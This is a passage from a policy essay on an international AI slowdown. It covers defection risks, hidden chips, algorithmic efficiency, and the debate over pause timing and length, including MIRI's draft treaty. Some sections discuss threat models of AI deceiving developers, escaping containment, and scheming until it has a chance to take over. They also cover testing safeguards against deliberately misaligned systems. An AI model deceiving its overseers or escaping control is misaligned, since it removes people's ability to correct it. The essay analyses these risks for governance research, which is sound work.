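Disputes unrelated to an agreement's subject can also destroy it. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) traced the decline of nuclear arms control partly to Russia's annexation of Crimea and its interference in the 2016 American election. Talks on a successor to New START stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kokotajlo's example for AI is a war over Taiwan. Even if AI had not caused the war, the two sides might stop sharing information about their AI programmes, and each would then have to assume that the other was racing.

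Once one country leaves an agreement, others may follow. The United States withdrew in 2020 from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, and Russia left in 2021, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024).

Friedman worries that Plan A's safeguard, keeping data centres where a rival can destroy them, could make a crisis worse. During a false alarm, a government might feel it had to strike or seize its rival's data centres before losing its own. Nuclear-armed countries avoid some of this pressure by keeping weapons that can survive a first attack, but a government couldn't count on exposed data centres to survive one.

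An agreement with an expiry date can end because of a delay or a disagreement about its replacement, even when nobody is determined to leave. Ed Ifft warned in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the United States and Russia might waste a five-year extension of New START, and they did reach the deadline without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the treaty's central limits for another year. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* explains that Trump declined and said he wanted a new arrangement that included China. On the day the treaty expired, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) circulated an Axios report that the two countries were close to a deal to keep observing it.

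Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits training compute, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke chose this arrangement because nobody can yet specify when it would be safe to relax the limits, and because governments are more likely to join if they know the agreement can end.

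A known end date would also let developers who expected the limits to lapse gather chips, plan large training runs in advance, and time their lobbying against renewal. In Plan A, a five-year term would expire just as companies approached top-expert-level AI, when the reward for leaving the agreement might be greatest. Automatic renewal would reduce the danger, because a government that wanted to leave would have to say so openly.

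Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement begins to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about four months. This exit would help members respond to an outsider, but if one of the two main powers left, the others would have only four months to prepare. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

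### Why defecting may become more tempting

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the decision to break an agreement as a trade-off between a better chance of winning the race and a higher risk of catastrophe. An agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the danger and if breaking it first gives a country only a small advantage.

The previous section's model of when a government should sign also applies to when it should stay. Suppose again that the two countries share the benefits equally and that the agreement carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a government puts the risk at 50% if the agreement collapses, it should stay unless defecting would give it more than an 85% chance of winning. If it later lowers that estimate to 20%, the threshold falls to 53%.

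A successful slowdown could weaken the motive for continuing it. After several quiet years, officials might conclude that AI was less dangerous than they had feared. If alignment research had reduced the danger, a breakdown of the agreement would do less harm. But if the years had been quiet because the agreement kept dangerous systems from being built, the danger would return once governments abandoned it.

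The advantage from defecting can also grow. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by copying and has less to copy as the gap narrows. This gives the leader time to discover a secret project and respond.

During the pause, however, both countries keep adding compute, which doubles every six months in the model. A follower that began cheating after two years would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader's level. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of them gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

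| Change to the agreement | How long the model supports cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries commit to verified extra safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's main pause is supposed to last about five years, far longer than any period in the table. The table's exact figures deserve little confidence, because Gan assumes how much each country values winning and takes several other inputs from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. Slower growth in compute would let the agreement last longer. A more robust conclusion is that if compute keeps growing, an agreement that deterred cheating when governments signed it may stop doing so without stronger monitoring.

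The model also suggests a conflict between making an agreement easy to sign and making it easy to keep. An even split is easiest to accept when both countries think they have an equal chance of winning. In Gan's model, a follower still six months behind the leader but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Plan A's open research may therefore make China more willing to join, but leave the United States with less time to respond if China later cheated.

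### What would help an agreement last

Inspections have solved only part of the problem in past agreements, but without them an agreement can appear healthy for decades because nobody can see that it has failed. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and no member has ever withdrawn from it, yet Boris Yeltsin admitted as Russia's president that his country had violated it.

Inspections let members see whether an agreement is working and let a government prove that it is complying, but this proof may not save the agreement. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Friedman argues more generally that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders and the balance of power change.

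Inspections also create a security risk that Gan's model leaves out. He cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is following the rules may also learn how to attack it or copy its methods. Designing monitoring equipment to reveal only whether a country has broken a rule could therefore do more to preserve an agreement than making the equipment cheaper.

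AI systems might eventually help build such equipment. Lifland guesses that Plan S would be more likely to decline than Plan A, partly because better AI could produce technologies that stabilise an agreement, though he is not confident. An online critic replied that moving closer to dangerous capabilities might weaken the agreement, because gradual progress lacks the clear line that a complete stop gives governments to defend.

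*AI 2040* imagines that reliable lie detection will arrive in 2037, allowing leaders to prove that they were not cheating and making a refusal to take the test suspicious. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, gives roughly a 70% chance that lie detection will become reliable in time, but notes that AI will be least able to help with enforcement when the agreement starts. On the forecasts above, more than three-quarters of the first decade's risk comes in the first five years, so tools that arrive in year eight would be too late for most of the agreements that fail.

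Shared benefits could help sooner to keep the agreement in place. In the scenario, Americans receive $45,000 a year from the proceeds of AI by 2032. The review argues that such payments would reduce some of the political risk and that Plan S, with slower economic growth, would probably be less stable. A president who ended the agreement might have to explain to voters why they should risk losing the payments.

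The same prosperity could create new disputes. Plan A also limits the number of robots each country may build, and the review predicts that China and the United States will disagree about how to set these limits. China would object to a limit per person, which would reduce its lead in robots, while the United States would object to one based on how many robots each country already had. Within the United States, Democrats might want strict limits to protect jobs, and Republicans might want generous ones to create wealth. The review therefore suggests leaving robots out of the original agreement, so that a dispute about jobs does not endanger the limits on AI.

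Friedman would start with much less than Plan A: narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each country could reverse. He also wants outside arbitration and domestic laws that could survive a change of government. Smaller commitments would give a new president less reason to leave, and each successful year could make larger ones easier to accept. But they would gain less time at first, a serious drawback if AI is about to automate its own development.

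If an agreement collapsed, Kokotajlo expects a messy and dangerous period in which the two countries would probably destroy each other's new data centres and might resume the race. He still thinks they would be no worse off than without the agreement, and perhaps somewhat better off, because alignment research would have advanced. The review agrees that what researchers know when a race resumes may matter more than how fast it goes. By this reasoning, an agreement that fails after five years can still have been worth making if the two countries use those years well and destroy the extra chips without starting a war.

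## How long hidden computing and better algorithms would leave a slowdown effective

An agreement can fail even if no government leaves it. A country might secretly build dangerous AI with chips that inspectors never found. Or researchers might discover methods so efficient that dangerous AI no longer needs a large data centre, in which case limits on large data centres would not prevent anyone from building it.

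### What a covert project could do with hidden chips

In *AI 2040*, inspectors find about 98.5% of the world's AI chips, and the plan has to work even if a covert project has the rest. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the team calculated such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI research accelerates itself and leads to superintelligence.

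The calculation depends on how much compute AI research needs. Researchers use chips for experiments, and a project that relies on AI researchers also needs chips to run them. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, then for a project with R times less compute,

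slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ R)

In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. A race would have produced superintelligence about a year later. The table applies the formula to that year of work. The last two columns assume that legal developers make their algorithms 1.5 times as efficient each year and that part of this progress reaches the covert project. They also assume that better algorithms help the covert project's research as much as extra chips would.

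| Hidden chips | Time needed with no outside help (80% range) | If 14% of progress leaks | If 67% of progress leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million, or 1.5% | 15 years (7–24) | 12 years | 7 years |
| 1.5 million | 26 years (10–44) | 17 years | 9 years |
| 500,000 | 62 years (18–120) | 30 years | 12 years |

The first row shows where "more than a decade" could come from. According to the plan, China would probably hide less computing than that row assumes. The plan's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million chips if it began a year before the agreement, before allowing for the chance of detection. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000.

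One reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work when Plan A makes companies publish nearly everything they discover. The authors accept that algorithms would spread. They very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach covert projects under open research, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres and could not leave. But they answer that chips don't spread in the same way, so the plan deliberately scales compute and holds algorithms back.

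Judging by the table, the readers seem to have a point. Open research cuts the time in the first row by more than half, so a project with 1.5% of the chips could finish before the ten-year agreement ends. A project with 500,000 chips would still need about 12 years, close to the 14 or so that one reader inferred from the scenario's charts. The safety margin therefore depends on China hiding much less than 1.5% of the chips, or on someone finding the project in time.

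A covert project could shorten its work further by stealing the weights of a top-expert-level model instead of developing its own. The scenario assumes that governments soon become confident they can prevent such theft. If they were not confident, its recommendation would be to stay paused.

In the scenario, a covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and the authors conclude that it would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that China might sign the agreement and cheat anyway, because slowing America down could leave China ahead even if its project never succeeded. The reader is right that the chance of winning does not settle whether cheating is worthwhile. But exposure could end an agreement that also benefits China, so whether cheating is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely inspectors and spies are to discover the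 project.

### Whether governments could find 98.5% of the chips

Today they probably could not. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world then had about 20 million, according to a figure cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The median estimate is about 3% of that total. The gap between the low and high estimates is about 6.5%, more than four times the share that Plan A expects to go missing.

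Trade records show only a small part of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes paid roughly $30,000 per restricted chip. At that price, the 50 shipments contained fewer than 500 chips.

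Under an agreement, China's government could declare many of the smuggled chips rather than hide them, if it knew where they were. Smuggled chips will also matter less as the world's stock grows. If there are 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones will be only 0.3% of the total. Whether inspectors can reach 98.5% depends mainly on how well governments track chips made between now and then, so better tracking would help a future agreement even if nobody is ready to negotiate one yet.

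### How better algorithms erode a limit on compute

A covert project can do more with the same chips as algorithms improve. One reader pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents can perform more than a million times as many operations per second as a human brain, which one estimate puts at 10¹⁵. If that estimate is roughly right, the hidden chips could already support a great deal of intelligence if the project knew how to use them.

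If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today / gᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models never tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²² in five years. If a slowdown cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the same capability would still need about 10²⁵ operations after five years.

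The next table shows what this means for someone with 100 H100 chips, which would fit in one room. It assumes each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 5 years | Training time on 100 chips | Time for the requirement to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 years | 11 years |
| 2.4-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 year | 5 years |
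| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 days | 2.6 years |

In the last row, inspectors would have to watch every university computer room. Alexander thinks that once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, two countries that don't trust each other can no longer rely on an agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Governments could keep lowering the legal limit on training runs as methods improved, but the limit would eventually cover machines too small and numerous for inspectors to find.

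### Which rate is realistic

Without a slowdown, sixfold is a reasonable guess and may be too low. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement. Epoch AI thinks training requirements may fall tenfold or more each year.

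backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, took Kaplan's figures as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and asked whether unmonitored chips might already be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, 500,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The estimate that a covert project needs a decade or more therefore can't rest on the size of a single training run. It has to rest on the compute needed for the many experiments that come before it.

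Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to think that limiting chips would slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which investment in compute feeds into algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. However, their model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is Plan A's main concern.

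Reducing a sixfold yearly gain to 1.5-fold means slowing algorithmic progress to less than a quarter of its usual speed. If the AI Futures Project's central estimate also applies to ordinary research, developers would have to do research with about a seventh as much compute. The range around that estimate implies a cut of between fivefold and fifteenfold.

Regulators who only review new methods would probably achieve less. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method has also made the model smarter, but by the time American regulators raise this with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Signs of scheming appear a month later, and world leaders must decide whether to fight over a technique that everyone is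 using. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress more than twofold. A twofold slowdown would leave a gain of about 2.4-fold a year, the middle row of the table, where a limit on compute loses most of its effect within five to ten years.

### Why small projects may benefit less

These figures probably overstate how much a small project would gain, because many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. If much of the sixfold gain is of this kind, nobody will be able to cut a 10²⁶-operation run to 10²² operations within five years.

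An experiment with small models supports the same conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year. The experiment used fairly easy tests and covered only pretraining, so it misses the later stages of training, which have contributed so much since. The results also suggest that governments should worry about the release of good training data as well as clever ideas.

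Other methods favour small projects. Distillation, for example, spares a developer much of the work of building a capability from scratch. Epoch AI warns that compute rules often fail to count distillation and synthetic data, even though pretraining no longer accounts for nearly all the compute behind a model. Distillation is a problem for Plan A, which keeps strong models available to the public. A covert project could train its own model on their answers even without their weights, and the AI Futures Project lists finding better ways to limit this as an open problem.

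### What could make the limits last longer

Proposals to keep compute limits effective differ mainly in whether they restrict chips or ideas. Their supporters' estimates of the time gained are guesses and do not all measure the same thing.

| Remedy | Time claimed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let compute grow and hold back algorithms | About 10 years, in *AI 2040* | A collapse would leave a huge stock of chips |
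| Restrict the supply of chips | 15–30 years | Algorithms keep improving and spreading |
| Dismantle the chip industry | 10–20 years to rebuild it | A small covert project becomes more powerful |
| Restrict publication | No figure | Cheating becomes harder to see |

Plan A takes the first approach, because nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. It would also encourage methods that depend on large scale, which legal projects could use but covert ones could not.

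The drawback, Forethought warned, is that the stock of chips would remain if the agreement collapsed. Forethought uses an estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With the growth in compute that Plan A allows, an explosion would be 25 times as fast if the agreement broke down in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040, when a year of progress might take less than a day. The 2040 figure is hard to believe because some experiments take weeks however many chips are available, but even a 25-fold acceleration would leave governments very little time to respond.

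Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. But under this approach, developers might rely on smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read, and better software would leak to covert projects. Forethought suggests designing algorithms to work well only on the special chips that legal projects use.

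The commenter who hoped for 15 to 30 years would go further and heavily restrict the supply of chips. Going by the AI Futures Project's estimate, stretching a three-year race to superintelligence to between 15 and 30 years would require roughly 8 to 19 times less compute for research. If only one year remained, it would require about 30 to 80 times less. A ban on new chips alone could not achieve such cuts. Governments would have to take most existing chips away from AI research, and the longer they waited, the deeper the cut would have to be.

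Chips are easier to police than ideas, so this remedy is more credible than asking regulators to judge every new method. But algorithms would keep improving, which would make the remaining chips more dangerous. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects new hardware that computes with physical processes instead of digital logic to become millions of times more efficient, and to become more widely used between 2030 and 2035. Nobody has yet shown that such machines can train leading models, but limits written for today's chips might not cover them.

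Another commenter proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy much of the existing stock of chips, the factories that make them, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest features. The companies' teams would disperse so that their know-how was lost too. The commenter thought that if the agreement then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. This would give governments time to negotiate a new agreement, an advantage none of the other remedies offers.

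One of the plan's authors replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more important. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips matters little in a world with hundreds of millions, but it could make its owner the leader in a world that has destroyed its chips, especially if the owner's algorithms became 10 or 100 times as efficient during the ban. The commenter answered that chips tend to fail after about five years of use and that spies would probably find the project. Even a successful project would have no large data centres or robot factories to take over, so it would have to build them in full view. If chips do fail after about five years, a project that needs more than a decade would have to replace its whole stock at least once.

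Dismantling the industry would also be extremely expensive. The supporter of this idea expected little damage outside AI, but the author pictured people having to live without computers. The damage depends largely on whether governments could remove the machines that make the most advanced chips and still leave the world enough ordinary chips.

### Why openness and secrecy pull in opposite directions

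The remaining remedy is to stop discoveries from spreading. A commenter who favoured it pointed out that the US government has restricted publication of military radar research since the Second World War, and of nuclear weapons research even more strictly. The version described earlier would limit new methods to researchers with security clearances. The commenter would ideally also ban new AI laboratories, investment in AI research and the training of new researchers.

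Restricting publication would keep many discoveries away from covert projects, but it would also remove the public scrutiny that Plan A relies on. Companies would again profit from secret methods and have more reason to race for them. Plan A makes research public partly to remove this incentive, since a company gains little from a discovery its rivals can use at once. But according to a commenter, one of the plan's authors has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation rather than openness.

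Secrecy protects an agreement better than open research only if regulators can slow algorithmic progress without the public's help. If open research helps regulators hold progress to 1.5-fold a year, and an estimated 67% of it leaks, a covert project's methods become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The covert project gains almost exactly as much if companies work in secret and only an estimated 14% leaks, but their algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. If regulators can hold the companies' progress to 1.5-fold a year despite the secrecy, the covert project's methods improve by only about 6% a year.

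## The objection that a pause near human level comes too late and lasts too briefly

Hidden chips and better algorithms limit how long a slowdown can work. Supporters of Plan A see this as a reason to reach human-level AI within a few years and use it for alignment research. Researchers at MIRI, and many others who favour Plan S, think governments should halt AI development much earlier and prepare to keep it halted for decades.

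Their case has six premises. Three of them imply that a pause near human level comes too late:

1. AI near human level may already be able to deceive its developers or escape, and developers may pass this point without noticing.
2. Stopping will be politically harder then than it is now.
3. If the pause fails, everything needed for a rapid restart will be in place.

The other three imply that the pause would be too short:

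4. Researchers may need decades to reach the understanding they lack.
5. Methods that work on human-level systems may fail on the first superintelligence, and nobody will get a second try.
6. A pause with a planned length invites people to resume on schedule, whatever the evidence says.

Someone could accept one half of this list without the other. The first half alone supports a pause that starts now but might last only five years, and the second half alone supports a thirty-year pause that starts when AI reaches human level. The case for an early pause of several decades depends on both halves.

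### Dangerous systems may arrive before the pause

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that anyone can stop at exactly the right moment. She argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that slowing down takes time, and models keep improving in the meantime. Nobody can tell how dangerous each new model is, so a government that waits until it is sure will start very late. *Stop AI Now*, a LessWrong post, adds that the head of a company might recognise a dangerous model and still be unable to stop, because the model has already escaped or nobody really controls the process any more.

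An online critic of Plan A doubted that even the best safeguards would contain AI that outperforms top experts, or that dozens of companies would use them every time, for years. If ten companies each train ten models on the way to human level, and each model has a 0.2% chance of a lapse that lets a dangerous system escape, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk from each model would have to be below about 0.01%. Companies could learn from one another's near misses, so later risks might be smaller than earlier ones.

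Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A would test its safeguards against AI systems that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The researchers would make sure that whatever skill these systems showed at hacking or manipulating people was too low to get them out of the data centre. Companies that no longer had to race would also have less reason to give up written reasoning that people can read. If a system escaped anyway, people would be ready to bargain with it.

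Another supporter of the plan said that if control failed below top-expert level, governments could pause at a lower level where it still worked. A critic replied that this would mean going back to models that predate chain-of-thought reasoning.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of human lapses than of models that nobody can contain. People can correct such mistakes, but will probably make more when they are in a hurry. This premise is therefore a stronger objection to Plan C, where one company has a few months, than to Plan A.

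### Stopping may become harder as AI becomes more valuable

In July 2026, Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, argued that pausing at human level would be harder than pausing as soon as possible. Human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby hard against a pause. Secret projects would also be harder to find, because one person in a garage with the latest model might be able to do research that used to require a team of PhDs.

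Dickens also distrusts the idea that a careful company should keep its lead until the last moment and then use it for safety work. Pausing would certainly ruin the company's prospects of profit, while continuing might kill everyone. He does not expect its leaders to weigh these dangers rationally, because they would have a strong incentive to believe that continuing is safe. By then, AI that replaces human labour might also have changed society so much that a plan made beforehand no longer works.

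Diplomacy would add to the delay. A commenter on Grace's post expected a first round of negotiations to fail, and a later one to produce a pause that began two years after governments agreed to it. If AI research continued at twice its earlier pace, those two years would bring as much progress as four years at the earlier pace.

Dickens mainly counters that many people already dislike AI and will dislike it much more if it takes their jobs. He hopes this will make a later pause easier, though he doesn't think anyone should wait for it. Governments can also move quickly when frightened. Another of Grace's commenters thought the US government could get about 80% of the way to a proper pause by ordering the leading American companies to stop and settling the details later. Others replied that an order that stopped public releases but not research might be worse than useless.

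It is less clear whether an early pause would help or hinder a later one. Grace expects it to help a great deal, because governments would already have systems for running one and the public would have seen that a pause could work. Her commenters compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments learned to produce vaccines quickly but many people came to oppose restrictions. One commenter thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. The effect may depend largely on whether the first pause produces anything useful.

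Dickens's argument is convincing for companies, whose reasons to continue grow with their profits, but less so for governments, because public fear of AI may grow along with its value. In the AI Futures Project's war games, fear sometimes brought the two governments together, but usually too late.

### A failed pause could restart faster than the original race

Under Plan A, the world's stock of chips would keep growing during the slowdown, and each year more companies and countries would have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Forethought points out that forbidden methods would also accumulate. Companies would publish the algorithms they discovered, including those governments considered too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once.

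Governments might be reluctant to carry out the plan's threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Forethought adds that destroying them would not be enough, because a country that still had its factories and robots could soon rebuild. The two countries would therefore have to destroy most of their physical economies, and they might have only a few days to decide.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but people would have to trust AI with that power before they had solved alignment.

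The danger of a faster restart should worry people with a moderate view of the risk more than it worries very pessimistic groups like MIRI. As Forethought notes, if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast can't make things much worse. But if the risk would otherwise be 10%, because shortages of compute would prevent an explosion, a huge stock of chips could make things far worse.

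An early halt only partly solves this problem. MIRI's proposed agreement would restrict research to slow the accumulation of dangerous methods, but countries would keep their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might therefore be able to break the agreement and advance quickly. They chose not to dismantle the chip industry because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They hope that inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

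### Alignment may need decades or better researchers

Someone can support a long halt without being confident that alignment will take decades. Suppose they think it equally likely that alignment needs a median of five years of work or a median of fifty. In the model used earlier, and without any help from AI, ten years would give researchers about a 40% chance of success, and thirty years about 63%. A reader of MIRI's proposal complained that it does not clearly distinguish between needing to halt for decades and possibly needing to. The claim that a halt might need to last decades is much easier to defend, and it is enough to justify having the option.

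Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, is more pessimistic. According to *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, he guesses that ordinary researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible-sounding method that did not work, and that everyone would then die. On this view, progress is limited by researchers' ability to recognise a solution, which more time may not improve.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain this worry on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare today's researchers with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold but could not tell real understanding from something that merely felt like it.

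If that comparison is right, it is a problem for Plan S too, because a halt that ends when experts agree on a solution would depend on the researchers whose judgement Yudkowsky distrusts. A long halt would then need either better researchers or a better way to check their work. Alexander hopes that AI systems will find a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about. The AI-written proofs of 2026 make this less unlikely, although someone would still have to judge whether the assumptions behind a proof fit a real system.

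There is little direct evidence on whether alignment research would take decades. Slow progress so far is weak evidence of what a much larger field could do. Quick progress on known failures in today's models is also weak evidence about how long it would take to align superintelligence.

### The first superintelligence leaves no room for error

Scientists usually learn by making mistakes and correcting them, and an alchemist's failed experiments did not endanger the rest of humanity. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers would have to solve those problems before observing them.

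Yudkowsky and Soares think it is possible in principle to work out a correct theory from little evidence. Einstein did so with general relativity, long before satellites showed that clocks in orbit run at a different speed. But even great scientists rarely manage this, and alignment researchers would have to do it when a mistake could kill everyone.

Plan A would approach superintelligence slowly, in small steps that should make each new system similar to the last. But one of these systems will be the first that is strong enough to take over if it tries. All earlier evidence will come from systems that had no such opportunity, so a scheming system might have behaved well until then.

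A pause at any level of capability gives researchers more time to prepare, but they still can't test their methods on a superintelligence before someone builds one. If systems near human level are safe to study, pausing there may leave a smaller gap between the systems researchers have tested and a superintelligence than pausing today would. Having only one try at aligning a superintelligence is therefore a good reason to demand more evidence before going on, but it doesn't show at which level of capability to wait for that evidence.

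### Who decides when a pause ends

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a way to put such a ban into practice. They suggest that governments might require several things before lifting the ban: years of successful alignment research, agreement among experts, strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and an internationally monitored project that was ready to proceed carefully.

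Plan A also lets governments extend its pause, but Alexander's willingness to wait until 2100 applies only after the handover to aligned AI systems. Before the handover, officials who had planned to resume in 2040 would hear every year that the agreement might collapse or that dangerous AI was becoming cheaper to train. They could easily come to accept a weak safety case.

In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Soares says that people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would then be to back off, but he expects people to push on. Even so, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

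A rule that requires consensus could instead prolong a halt well after alignment was solved, because some experts will always disagree. Governments that saw no way to end the halt properly might leave the agreement. One of Grace's commenters thought a pause had no chance without a framework that set the conditions for ending or extending it. Plan A needs such a framework as much as Plan S does.

### MIRI's agreement in detail

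*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shows how limits like those of Scher and colleagues might work in law. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². The draft treaty adds a limit of 10²³ operations on further training of any existing model, including those built before the treaty. It presents these numbers as guesses that experts would need to revise.

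A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would submit its training code to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The agency could watch the run, ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, countries would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the previous section, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore secretly break the reporting rule with a legal cluster, but training a forbidden model would be much harder.

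The agency's director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need approval from a 15-member council that included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of just the United States and China, because fewer members could change the rules faster. Other countries might find the larger council fairer, but it could be slower to act when a new algorithm suddenly made the old limit unsafe.

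The agreement depends on restricting research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they note that a single breakthrough can bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. They think research bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

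The bans would have to work very well. Governments would have to hold algorithmic progress to about 12% a year to keep a legal training run from becoming more than ten times as effective over twenty years. At the 1.5-fold yearly gain hoped for in Plan A, the same run would become more than 3,000 times as effective.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and allow only approved methods in the training runs they monitor. That might work for leading researchers in countries that enforce the agreement. Over several decades, though, universities could teach the same skills to many more people unless governments restricted that too.

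Some people object that the ban would hold back alignment research that needs stronger models or large amounts of compute. The draft treaty partly addresses this by letting two-thirds of the council approve exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A safety team that needed to run a larger experiment could request an exception, although every exception would create an opportunity to build something dangerous.

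Scher and colleagues also argue for a long halt even if researchers solve alignment quickly, because governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and the concentration of power. During a halt, countries would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% risk of extinction intolerable. They recognise that governments are not yet willing to sign an agreement, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

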